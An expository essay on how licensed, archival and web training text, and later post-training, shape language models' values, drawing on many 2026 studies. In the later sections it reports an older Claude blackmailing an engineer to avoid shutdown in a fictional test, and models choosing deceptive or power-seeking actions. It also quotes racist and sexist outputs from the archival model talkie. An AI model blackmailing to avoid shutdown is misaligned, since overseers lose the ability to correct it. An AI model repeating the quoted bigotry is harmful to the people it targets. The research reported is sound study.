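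Pleias, a French company, released three base models in late 2024, the largest with 3 billion parameters. It trained them on Common Corpus, which is supposed to contain only public-domain and permissively licensed text and so belongs roughly in the middle grade. Bommarito and colleagues, who were promoting a rival corpus, say that even a cursory look turned up a significant amount of copyrighted or restricted material. If they are right, the Pleias models were not trained only on public-domain and permissively licensed text. Common Corpus also has many old books and newspapers, so an old-fashioned answer from one of these models could be due to the age of the text.

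GPT-NL, the model that relies partly on contracts for its training text, has reached its first users. KB, the Dutch national library, dates the model's soft launch as a beta version to February 2026. The library is studying whether an assistant can help people search newspapers, books and magazines more than 140 years old. Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026) describes further government projects to test the model. The intended users are universities, researchers and public authorities, according to CIO Platform's *Dutch GPT‑NL is ready for use* (2026).

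These trials should show whether GPT-NL is useful to a librarian or a civil servant, but are less likely to show whether it can tell teasing from an insult. The technology news site IO+ reports that the developers designed it for settings such as government, finance and healthcare rather than casual chat. If it turned out to be stiff with slang, the cause could be either this choice of purpose or its training text. The text also leans toward professional settings, since besides the newspapers, TNO names the Dutch central bank, a legal consultancy and the Utrecht archive as contributors.

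### Models that stop at a date

Other developers use only old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. The developers chose that cutoff because later works were still under copyright in the United States. The text consists of books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, so nearly all of it is licensed institutional text in the strict sense.

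Historians also want such models because a model trained on the modern web has learned how the First World War ended, and prompting it to answer as if it were 1913 doesn't reliably suppress that knowledge. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) presents Ranke-4B, a family of models from Zurich trained only on text from before cut-off dates ranging from 1913 to 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on English text from 1700 to 1913.

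Some of talkie's answers are racist or sexist. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) report that when a user asked talkie whether it would let a Black professor teach its child, it said it would not, because the association would harm the child, and added that Black professors should teach only Black pupils. They also quote it describing a woman as "inferior to a man intellectually".

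*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. The researchers prompted two of them with the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller model produced a stock villain of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one wrote in the style of a demographer but invented its statistics. Its output put 700,000 foreign Jews in the province and, three lines away, only 82,000 Jews in total. A filter for insults might catch the tavern-keeper but miss the false statistics, which read like an official report.

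Given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice with no ethnic subject. The researchers point out that their first prompt named the topic, so the hostile answer shows that the model can produce such text, but not how often it would do so when the prompt doesn't name the topic.

Most of the makers regard such output as a sign of success. *Wieszcz-XIX* treats it as evidence that the model has learned its period's writing without cleaning it up, and argues that suppressing it would make the model less useful to historians. *TimeCapsule* (2026) takes the same view of a corpus of 16 billion words from nineteenth-century texts, in which masculine pronouns outnumber feminine ones five to one, and keeps the imbalance in the name of "archival honesty". *Lüshi-1840* (2026) warns that its Classical Chinese model reproduces its sources' views on gender,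 ethnicity and social rank. Göttlich and colleagues say that their models reproduce a period's beliefs and moral judgements more reliably than a modern model told to play a part. But they also report a warning from Ahmad, a contributor to their workshop, that these models condense whatever happened to survive in archives and get scanned.

### The period or the archive

Polay and colleagues attribute talkie's bigotry to the archive it was trained on. They argue that the model presents the views of a white, male elite as those of 1930 because its makers used text that was easy to get. Much writing was never printed, many printed works are not yet digitised, and most scanned handwriting has no transcript. The makers have not released the corpus, so outsiders can't check how far this is true.

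The age of the text surely explains much of the answer about the professor. In a 1942 national survey, only about 30% of white Americans said that Black and white children should go to the same schools, so support for segregation extended far beyond the people who wrote books. But talkie's answer reads as if every parent were white. Millions of Black parents lived in the United States in 1930, and Black newspapers such as the *Chicago Defender* regularly attacked segregation. A model that represented the whole population should sometimes give the answer those parents would have given, but a single screenshot isn't enough to tell whether talkie ever does.

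Copyright matters here only because it set the cutoff date for talkie's training text, since racist and anti-racist books lose their copyright on the same schedule. In a podcast interview that Polay and colleagues quote, Duvenaud said the 1930s was the latest period with "almost zero legal headaches". A developer who accepts open licences can use recent text, as Comma's makers mostly did, and so has much less reason to expect the resulting model to express talkie's opinions. If Comma gave the same answer as talkie about the professor, the age of the training text would be a poor explanation for that answer.

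The institutions behind the text also affect what a model learns. Books from Harvard's library supply 97.7% of TypewriterLM's corpus. Luo and colleagues added parliamentary debates, trials at London's Old Bailey and a collection of written dialogues to broaden it, but these make up less than half a per cent of the total. Servants and street traders speak in the Old Bailey records, mostly as defendants, victims and witnesses, but the corpus contains far more text in which their employers write about them.

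One answer can't represent what a whole period thought about empire. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes a question about how Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, judged the British official Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. Basu credited Indians, who had founded the Hindu College well before Macaulay's famous memorandum. One of the wrong options comes from an 1882 commission of the colonial government, which credited Macaulay. Both texts are old and now count as licensed, but a model trained only on the commission's report would learn the account that credits Macaulay.

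### A twin trained on the web

Unlike the other released models, talkie has a "modern twin", which Levine and colleagues trained with the same design and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a filtered web corpus. They built the twin to compare abilities. Talkie did worse on average, but leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap in knowledge.

Underwood and colleagues tested how well both twins fit the past. They wrote 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, including books, letters, diaries and trial records. The table shows how often each model gave the genuine answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

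| Model | Filling gaps in period text | Writing from a given viewpoint or in a given form | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 39.5% | 24.9% | 44.0% |
| Web-trained twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | 34.1% |
| Talkie, chat version | 37.4% | 23.8% | 25.1% |

Talkie is clearly better than its twin at recognising how people wrote. It is much less impressive in the middle column, which includes the question about Macaulay. Each question had between three and seven wrong options, so guessing would be right between an eighth and a quarter of the time. Talkie seems to have learned the sound of the period far better than which side a particular writer would take. (The web twin may do worse than guessing because some wrong options are in modern prose, which it finds more probable.)

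The differences between the twins must come mainly from their text, but the texts differ in more than age. The text used to train talkie is in the public domain and mostly edited, while its twin's contains a great deal of unlicensed and unedited writing. Nearly all of talkie's text also came from scans. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old text reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. If talkie knows little about some custom, people of the period may have ignored it, publishers may have left it out, or scanning may have garbled the page.

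A question about manners in today's English could also make a model trained on old text look more ignorant of them than it is. Luo and colleagues had a language model rewrite everyday questions from HellaSwag in an older style, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while the score of GPT-2 XL, a web-trained model from 2019, fell from 48% to 41%.

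The twins would be a good pair for a study of values because they have the same design and size. The best-known experiment on talkie's moral views, *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), instead compared talkie with gpt-5.5, a far more capable chatbot. The paper acknowledges that the two differ in style and ability as well as in the date of their training text.

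The researchers took 12 questions from old opinion polls and turned them into unfinished sentences. A question Gallup asked in 1936, about whether a wife should earn money if her husband could support her, became a sentence about a married woman taking a paid job. Each model had to supply a verdict and a reason. The researchers sampled many completions, discarded muddled ones, and favoured the position the model took most often. That suits the guessing game they were making, but it hides how often the model took the other side. About four-fifths of Americans disapproved of the working wife in 1936, and a single answer leaves out the views of the rest. The poll also took place during the Depression, when many people accused such wives of taking men's jobs, and talkie's training text ends before most of the Depression.

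Then 240 people talked to one of the models and tried to predict its answers. A typical session lasted 22 minutes. Those who got talkie lowered their rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty from 5.5 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while the rating barely changed among those who got gpt-5.5. Yakura and colleagues are clear that talking to the model doesn't establish what people in 1930 believed.

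### Modern text and modern teachers

Models trained on old text are informative only if later text stays out, and some always gets in. The 13-billion-parameter talkie learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo and colleagues traced what TypewriterLM learned about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to the way libraries catalogue journals. A library may date a journal by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can be dated before 1913.

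Such slips are rare. When Luo and colleagues asked about events after each model's cut-off, the chat version of talkie showed some knowledge of 0.9% of them, and no version of TypewriterLM showed knowledge of more than 0.6%. Values are harder to check because they have no date. A description of the Civil Rights Act plainly comes from modern training text, but approval of a wife having a job could come from modern text or from one of the many people who already approved in 1910.

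Post-training lets in more outside influence. Levine and colleagues began talkie's post-training with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and other old reference works. Its advice about conduct may therefore follow a manual they chose as teaching material, which may not match the balance of opinion in the rest of the text. They then used Anthropic's Claude to score talkie's answers and hold practice conversations with it, which they admit pulls talkie towards the present. After this stage, a smaller version answered in the numbered lists typical of modern web articles.

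Luo and colleagues tried to prevent this in TypewriterLM. Every answer in its post-training data had to come from a passage written before 1913 and use only words from that passage and a short list of function words. Some of the example dialogues take the assistant's lines directly from parliamentary speeches. But Claude wrote the first thousand instructions, and a modern model chose which examples were good enough to keep.

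Models trained on recent licensed text have the same problem, but it is harder to notice because there are no anachronisms to reveal it. Willison calls models "vegan" if their developers used only licensed or out-of-copyright text. Comma's base model was meant to qualify, but Willison expected any chat version to have trouble qualifying, because most of the available tuning data comes from models trained on unlicensed text. GPT-NL may have a little of this problem from pretraining. Van Oort and colleagues include some synthetically augmented Dutch text in its pretraining corpus, and if a web-trained model helped to produce that text, GPT-NL may have picked up some of that model's habits. If a chat version of Comma gave relaxed, sensible advice about paying a builder in cash, it might have learned that from Stack Exchange or from the chatbot that wrote its tuning conversations.

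## What post-training keeps and changes

Few people use a base model, so a difference between a model trained on court opinions and one trained on forums matters to most users only if it remains after post-training.

### How later training changes an answer

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the assistant's side of example conversations. Next, people or other models pick the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which can give any answer a score. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant using the choices themselves.

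Developers normally penalise the assistant for moving too far from the model it started as, because otherwise it may find strange answers that score well and help nobody. With that penalty, the ideal result has a simple form, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × reward)

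The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so one must still rescale the results to add up to 1. A weaker penalty gives a larger *β*. In this ideal case, post-training raises or lowers the probabilities that the original model already gives to answers.

Suppose the two invented models from the earlier calculation, with approval rates of 65% and 35% for paying a builder in cash, now get the same post-training. The graders dislike advice that might help someone dodge tax, so the training divides the odds of approval by nine. The first model's approval rate falls to 17% and the second's to 6%. If the training divides the odds by 100 instead, the rates fall to 1.8% and 0.5%, and a user who asked the plain question would hardly notice a difference.

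The odds of approval in the first model are still about three and a half times those in the second. If the user asks what people on a building site would say, and that context pushes both models back towards approval, the old difference could reappear. Real training only approximates the formula, but the example shows why two assistants can agree on a plain question and still differ when asked for another point of view.

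### Reward models have a pretraining of their own

Developers usually make a reward model by training an existing language model to output scores. The reward model may therefore bring values from its own pretraining, even though the formula treats the reward as external.

Christian and colleagues examined ten leading open reward models, all built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained a Gemma version and a Llama version on the same preference data, yet the Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest.

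To measure this more generally, Christian and colleagues used lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as success and skill) and communion (such as love and friendship). Across 27 positively worded prompts, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. On average, Gemma's ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while Llama's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. The original pretrained models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words.

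The researchers then trained their own reward models from one Llama and one Gemma model, using the same settings and preference data. The gap between the two was widest at the start of training. With about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed early, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. In other runs, with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a different source, it took roughly 100,000 to largely remove the gap.

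A big developer could manage that number, but it wasn't enough for every model. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the others after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models differed strikingly from each other after more than 630,000 comparisons, though that team used a method designed to preserve part of the original model, which may have preserved its values too.

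This is good evidence that the choice of base model affects what a reward model favours. It is weaker evidence about the effect of training text, because Llama and Gemma also differ in design and size, and their makers don't publish the text. One-word answers are also very different from advice about a noisy neighbour. Still, a developer who has trained a base model on licensed text might tune it with a reward model built on Llama, and the assistant would learn partly from the values of a model trained on unlicensed text.

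### Moral concepts before and after tuning

Post-training would be easier if base models already distinguished the main kinds of moral concern. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for these distinctions inside seven base models and their tuned versions, using moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

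For each moral concern, the researchers gave the models about 200 short scenarios and averaged the resulting internal numbers. They subtracted the average for other scenarios to get a direction for that concern, such as loyalty. They then ran Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern through the models, and checked whether posts about loyalty lay further along the loyalty direction than other posts.

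All five concerns were separable in all seven base models, though often only modestly. In the weakest cases, a post about the concern would lie further along than a comparison post only slightly more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On average, authority was the easiest concern to separate and loyalty the hardest.

The effect of post-training on these distinctions varied by model family. Care became much more distinct in the smaller Llama model, as did sanctity in a Mistral model. All five became less distinct in the smallest Qwen model, while the largest Llama barely changed. Yu and colleagues conclude that post-training rewires moral structure that pretraining has already created.

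All seven base models had learned from web-scale text, so the study can't show whether a corpus of rulings and company filings would produce the same structure. Such a corpus probably would for authority and fairness, which courts discuss often. But a model can recognize that a post is about loyalty without valuing loyalty or knowing how much of it friends expect. Yu and colleagues used breaches of social convention as the baseline for measuring moral concerns, so their results reveal little about manners and customs, which institutional text probably covers least.

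### One value that lasted and one that faded

The clearest evidence that pretraining text can still affect a model after post-training comes from the experiment with stories about AI. Tice and colleagues gave their four pretrained models identical post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 preference comparisons. They then told each model to be helpful, harmless and honest and repeated the questions. The model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 34% of the time, down from 45% before post-training. The model also trained on text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time, so the gap between the two models shrank from 36 points to 25.

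The model trained on text about badly behaved AI started out worse behaved than the one trained on ordinary text, but ended up slightly better behaved after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that the bad examples made the behaviour easier for later training to target, an explanation like the one for 4chan posts. Post-training can therefore reverse a difference created by pretraining as well as shrink it.

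The safety examples used in post-training mostly concerned dangerous requests and abusive language, while the test questions were about deception and seizing power. Commercial developers also use longer and more varied training. For both reasons, the experiment likely overstates how much would survive in a commercial product.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, got a less durable result. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on roughly 2,500 generated documents that presented concern for animals favourably, and another on a similar number of questions and answers with the same outlook. They then trained both on ordinary examples unrelated to animals. Another language model graded their answers to 26 questions about animal welfare, and the table shows the average scores.

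| Unrelated examples afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents had a large advantage at first, partly because they contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 unrelated examples. However, scores for compassion towards people, which the documents never mentioned, stayed higher than those of a model trained on documents about urban density, even after further tuning, though this result is based on only 15 questions.

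Brazilek and Tidmarsh think the order of training may explain why their result differs from that of Tice and colleagues. They added documents to a model that Meta had already tuned as an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues started with base models. Tice and colleagues also added roughly a thousand times as much text, about 5.5 billion tokens of stories and articles. Training on an institutional corpus is more like the study by Tice and colleagues, because the corpus's assumptions run through the whole of pretraining.

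Many of the animal documents looked like institutional reports or policy papers, and appeals to trusted institutions were especially effective. The documents described animal welfare as something that competent organisations take into account, and none contained an instruction to care about animals. Official prose can evidently change a model's values without stating a moral rule, at least when thousands of documents repeat the same association. Real agency reports are less focused on a single message, but they do repeat some assumptions, such as that a person with a grievance should go through the proper channel.

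### Where training is thin

An assistant may behave according to its post-training in familiar situations and fall back on its pretraining in unfamiliar ones. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues propose this explanation for why an older version of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, often blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown in a fictional test. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, but in the test it was working as an agent that could use tools such as email.

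Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits that idea. The researchers then trained a base model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AI characters. After ordinary tuning, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without them. In separate runs, the benefit of the documents lasted through further reinforcement learning.

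Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations very similar to those in the test cut the rate of bad behaviour only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, but training on examples so close to the test did not carry over well to a broader audit. Training on advice to users facing their own dilemmas worked better on the audit and took far less text.

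In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on generated documents about how a model should behave, after pretraining but before alignment training. They report that models trained on documents about different specifications could then learn different values from identical alignment training.

Anthropic has not solved the problem of predicting how training will shape its models' alignment. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the company increasingly needs to study what happens inside its models, partly for this purpose. If a model falls back on its pretraining where later training gave little guidance, an assistant built on institutional text might sound relaxed and sensible on subjects its developers covered, but oddly official when a user asks for help teasing a brother about his cooking. This is an extrapolation,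 because Anthropic's experiments concern agents in high-stakes dilemmas and models trained on web text.

### How tuning can exaggerate one side

Post-training can also introduce differences that pretraining did not produce. An early study by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), compared models' answers to American opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. The base models they tested tended to resemble people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's models tuned with human feedback were closer to liberal, well-educated and wealthier people. On many questions, one of the tuned models put nearly all its probability on a single answer, even where Americans disagreed. The base and tuned models differed in more than their tuning, and all are now obsolete, but the pattern prompted more controlled work.

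Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, used the same polls to control the balance of opinion exactly. They selected questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They then made 11 sets of training examples, varying the share that gave one group's answer from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and trained three base models on each set.

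To measure the result, they counted how often a model matched each group's majority answer and calculated

agreement with group 1 = matches with group 1 ÷ (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2).

If 60% of the examples favour group 1, a model that scores 0.6 has reproduced that balance, and one that scores 0.8 has exaggerated it. All five combinations of training methods exaggerated the imbalance on questions that the examples covered. On other questions, the models also moved towards the larger group, but less, and increasing the majority beyond 70% had little extra effect.

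The exaggeration remained when Liu and colleagues counted the full probabilities instead of just the most likely answer. So it doesn't happen only because a model that is 60% sure chooses the same side every time. It mostly disappeared when they trained and tested the models with reasoning before each answer, and the scores then roughly followed the balance of the examples.

The training method also mattered. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) found that different preference-training methods produce different values from the same data. Liu and colleagues later found that a second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced examples could remove a model's existing lean. With DPO, balanced examples left the lean almost unchanged, and correcting an extreme lean took a clear majority of examples from the other side. Some training sequences that included reinforcement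 learning couldn't correct the lean with any mixture of examples.

An even-handed final stage of training might cancel what the base model learned from institutions if that stage is supervised fine-tuning and covers the relevant questions. With DPO, the developer might instead need to overrepresent the people whom institutions underrepresent, and would first have to know which way the base model leans.

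Liu and colleagues also found that opinions can spread from one model to another through apparently neutral examples. They had models with strong leans answer 5,000 questions from each of three tests, including one of school mathematics, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models acquired the same leans in every combination the researchers tried. A developer who uses an existing chatbot to write neutral-looking exercises for a licensed model could therefore pass on some of the chatbot's opinions.

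### Losing the other point of view

A strong default need not be a problem if users can change it. An assistant might suggest a recipe with meat and then switch when it learns that the user is vegan. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether a model trained towards one point of view can still express the other on request.

They used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, one for each end of a cultural scale such as individualism and collectivism. There were six scales. They trained copies of three models towards each end, and saved the copies at intervals. At each stage they measured three abilities on questions they had kept out of training:

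- which answer the model gave when the prompt named no point of view;
- whether it gave the right answer for each side when told to follow that side's principle;
- whether it could recognise which answer expressed which side.

With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon gave the favoured answer to nearly every neutral question, even about work and family, which were missing from training. As training continued, they became less able to take the opposing side when told to, and in many cases they could no longer identify that side's answer. Only a small share of the failures were refusals to follow an instruction the models had understood. DPO and reinforcement learning produced the same general pattern.

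The damage took longer to appear when the models wrote freely. Some could still argue for the opposing side in their own words after they had stopped choosing its answer on multiple-choice questions, but that ability also declined with more training.

Dierking and colleagues then took Llama models that had almost completely lost the ability to follow or recognise the opposing side, and trained them briefly to match answers with points of view. Both abilities rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models mostly kept their trained default. The recognition questions and the instructions had similar wording, so some of the recovery may come from practice with that format. But the quick recovery suggests the models still had most of the knowledge.

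The experiment used deliberately one-sided training, and commercial developers rarely push a single value so hard. Its results are therefore evidence of a risk, not an estimate of how much current assistants have lost. The recovery is more informative about licensed models. Llama was trained on a huge amount of ordinary writing before the one-sided training, and a model trained only on official text may have no comparable knowledge to recover.

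Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to stop one view from taking over. The developer chooses a target for how often each view should appear, and training penalises the assistant for departing from it. In the ideal case, the share of each view becomes proportional to

(share under ordinary training)^(1 − *α*) × (target share)^*α*,

where *α* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly the target counts. Suppose ordinary training would give one view 99% of the time and the target is 60%. With *α* at one half, that view's share falls to about 92%, and the other's rises from 1% to about 8%. In early tests, the method moved models closer to their targets.

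The mathematics also implies a limit that matters for institutional text. The correction changes how often a view appears, but not the mix of answers within that view. If a model knows the case against a speed limit only from a haulage firm's letter to the council, the assistant will make the firm's case more often without starting to sound like the drivers who think the limit is silly.

### What a licensed model could still learn late

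No published study has compared the values of a licensed model and a web-trained one after the same post-training. The claims that follow are therefore inferences from models that were all trained on plenty of informal writing.

Tone is probably the easiest gap to fill. A few thousand friendly conversations should teach a model to use contractions, keep its answers short and drop the institutional style. But a friendly tone could make the other gaps harder to notice, since the model may still give the same advice as a government leaflet.

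Developers can also give the model written principles, such as that the law doesn't determine what is decent, or that the assistant should warn users when a lawful act is likely to offend. The results from Anthropic suggest that a model will apply such principles more widely if it also learns the reasons for them. But the second principle helps only if the model knows which lawful acts offend people. A model could recite it and still not understand why a guest shouldn't ask what the host's house cost.

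For common questions, developers could write good answers about cash payments, noisy neighbours and forgotten birthdays, or add documents that report survey findings. Documents may be better for teaching facts. Kutasov and colleagues found that models learned facts about Claude's principles more reliably from documents than from chats containing the same information. They suspect that training on chats containing facts that are new to the model may teach it that the assistant makes things up. Neither method can cover every custom, though, and the opinion experiments suggest that training transfers only partly to questions it left out.

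A feel for how a particular group argues, jokes or objects is the hardest thing to add in post-training. Preference training is especially poorly suited to adding it because graders can choose only between answers the model produces. Suppose a bus driver's typical joke about a new speed limit has a probability of one in a million under the base model. If the developer samples 100 answers to each prompt, the joke will turn up about once in every 10,000 prompts. Graders would mostly choose the least stiff of several stiff jokes, and the reward model would learn to give higher scores to a mild imitation of humour.

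People who write example conversations can contribute jokes and complaints that the model would never have produced. They would need to come from many groups and write about many subjects, but developers often hire them to show what a good assistant says, which seldom includes complaints. If there are few examples, the model may learn how a group talks but not what it thinks, and invent the group's opinions. A user from outside the group could not easily tell.

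An assistant would probably represent some dissenting views better than others. Post-training could teach it to give a fair account of the formal arguments it already knows. But if a user asked for a range of views on the speed limit, the assistant might offer only those that reached the council's file, and the user might mistake these for the full range.

Adding conversation before post-training looks more promising. In the AI experiment, Tice and colleagues put the good examples, about 500 million tokens, only in a final stretch of base training. After post-training, that model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen such examples throughout. A developer could add everyday conversation at the same stage if enough people agreed to license it. But 500 million tokens is roughly a hundred times what volunteers recorded for the British National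 Corpus, and the examples in the experiment covered only one subject.
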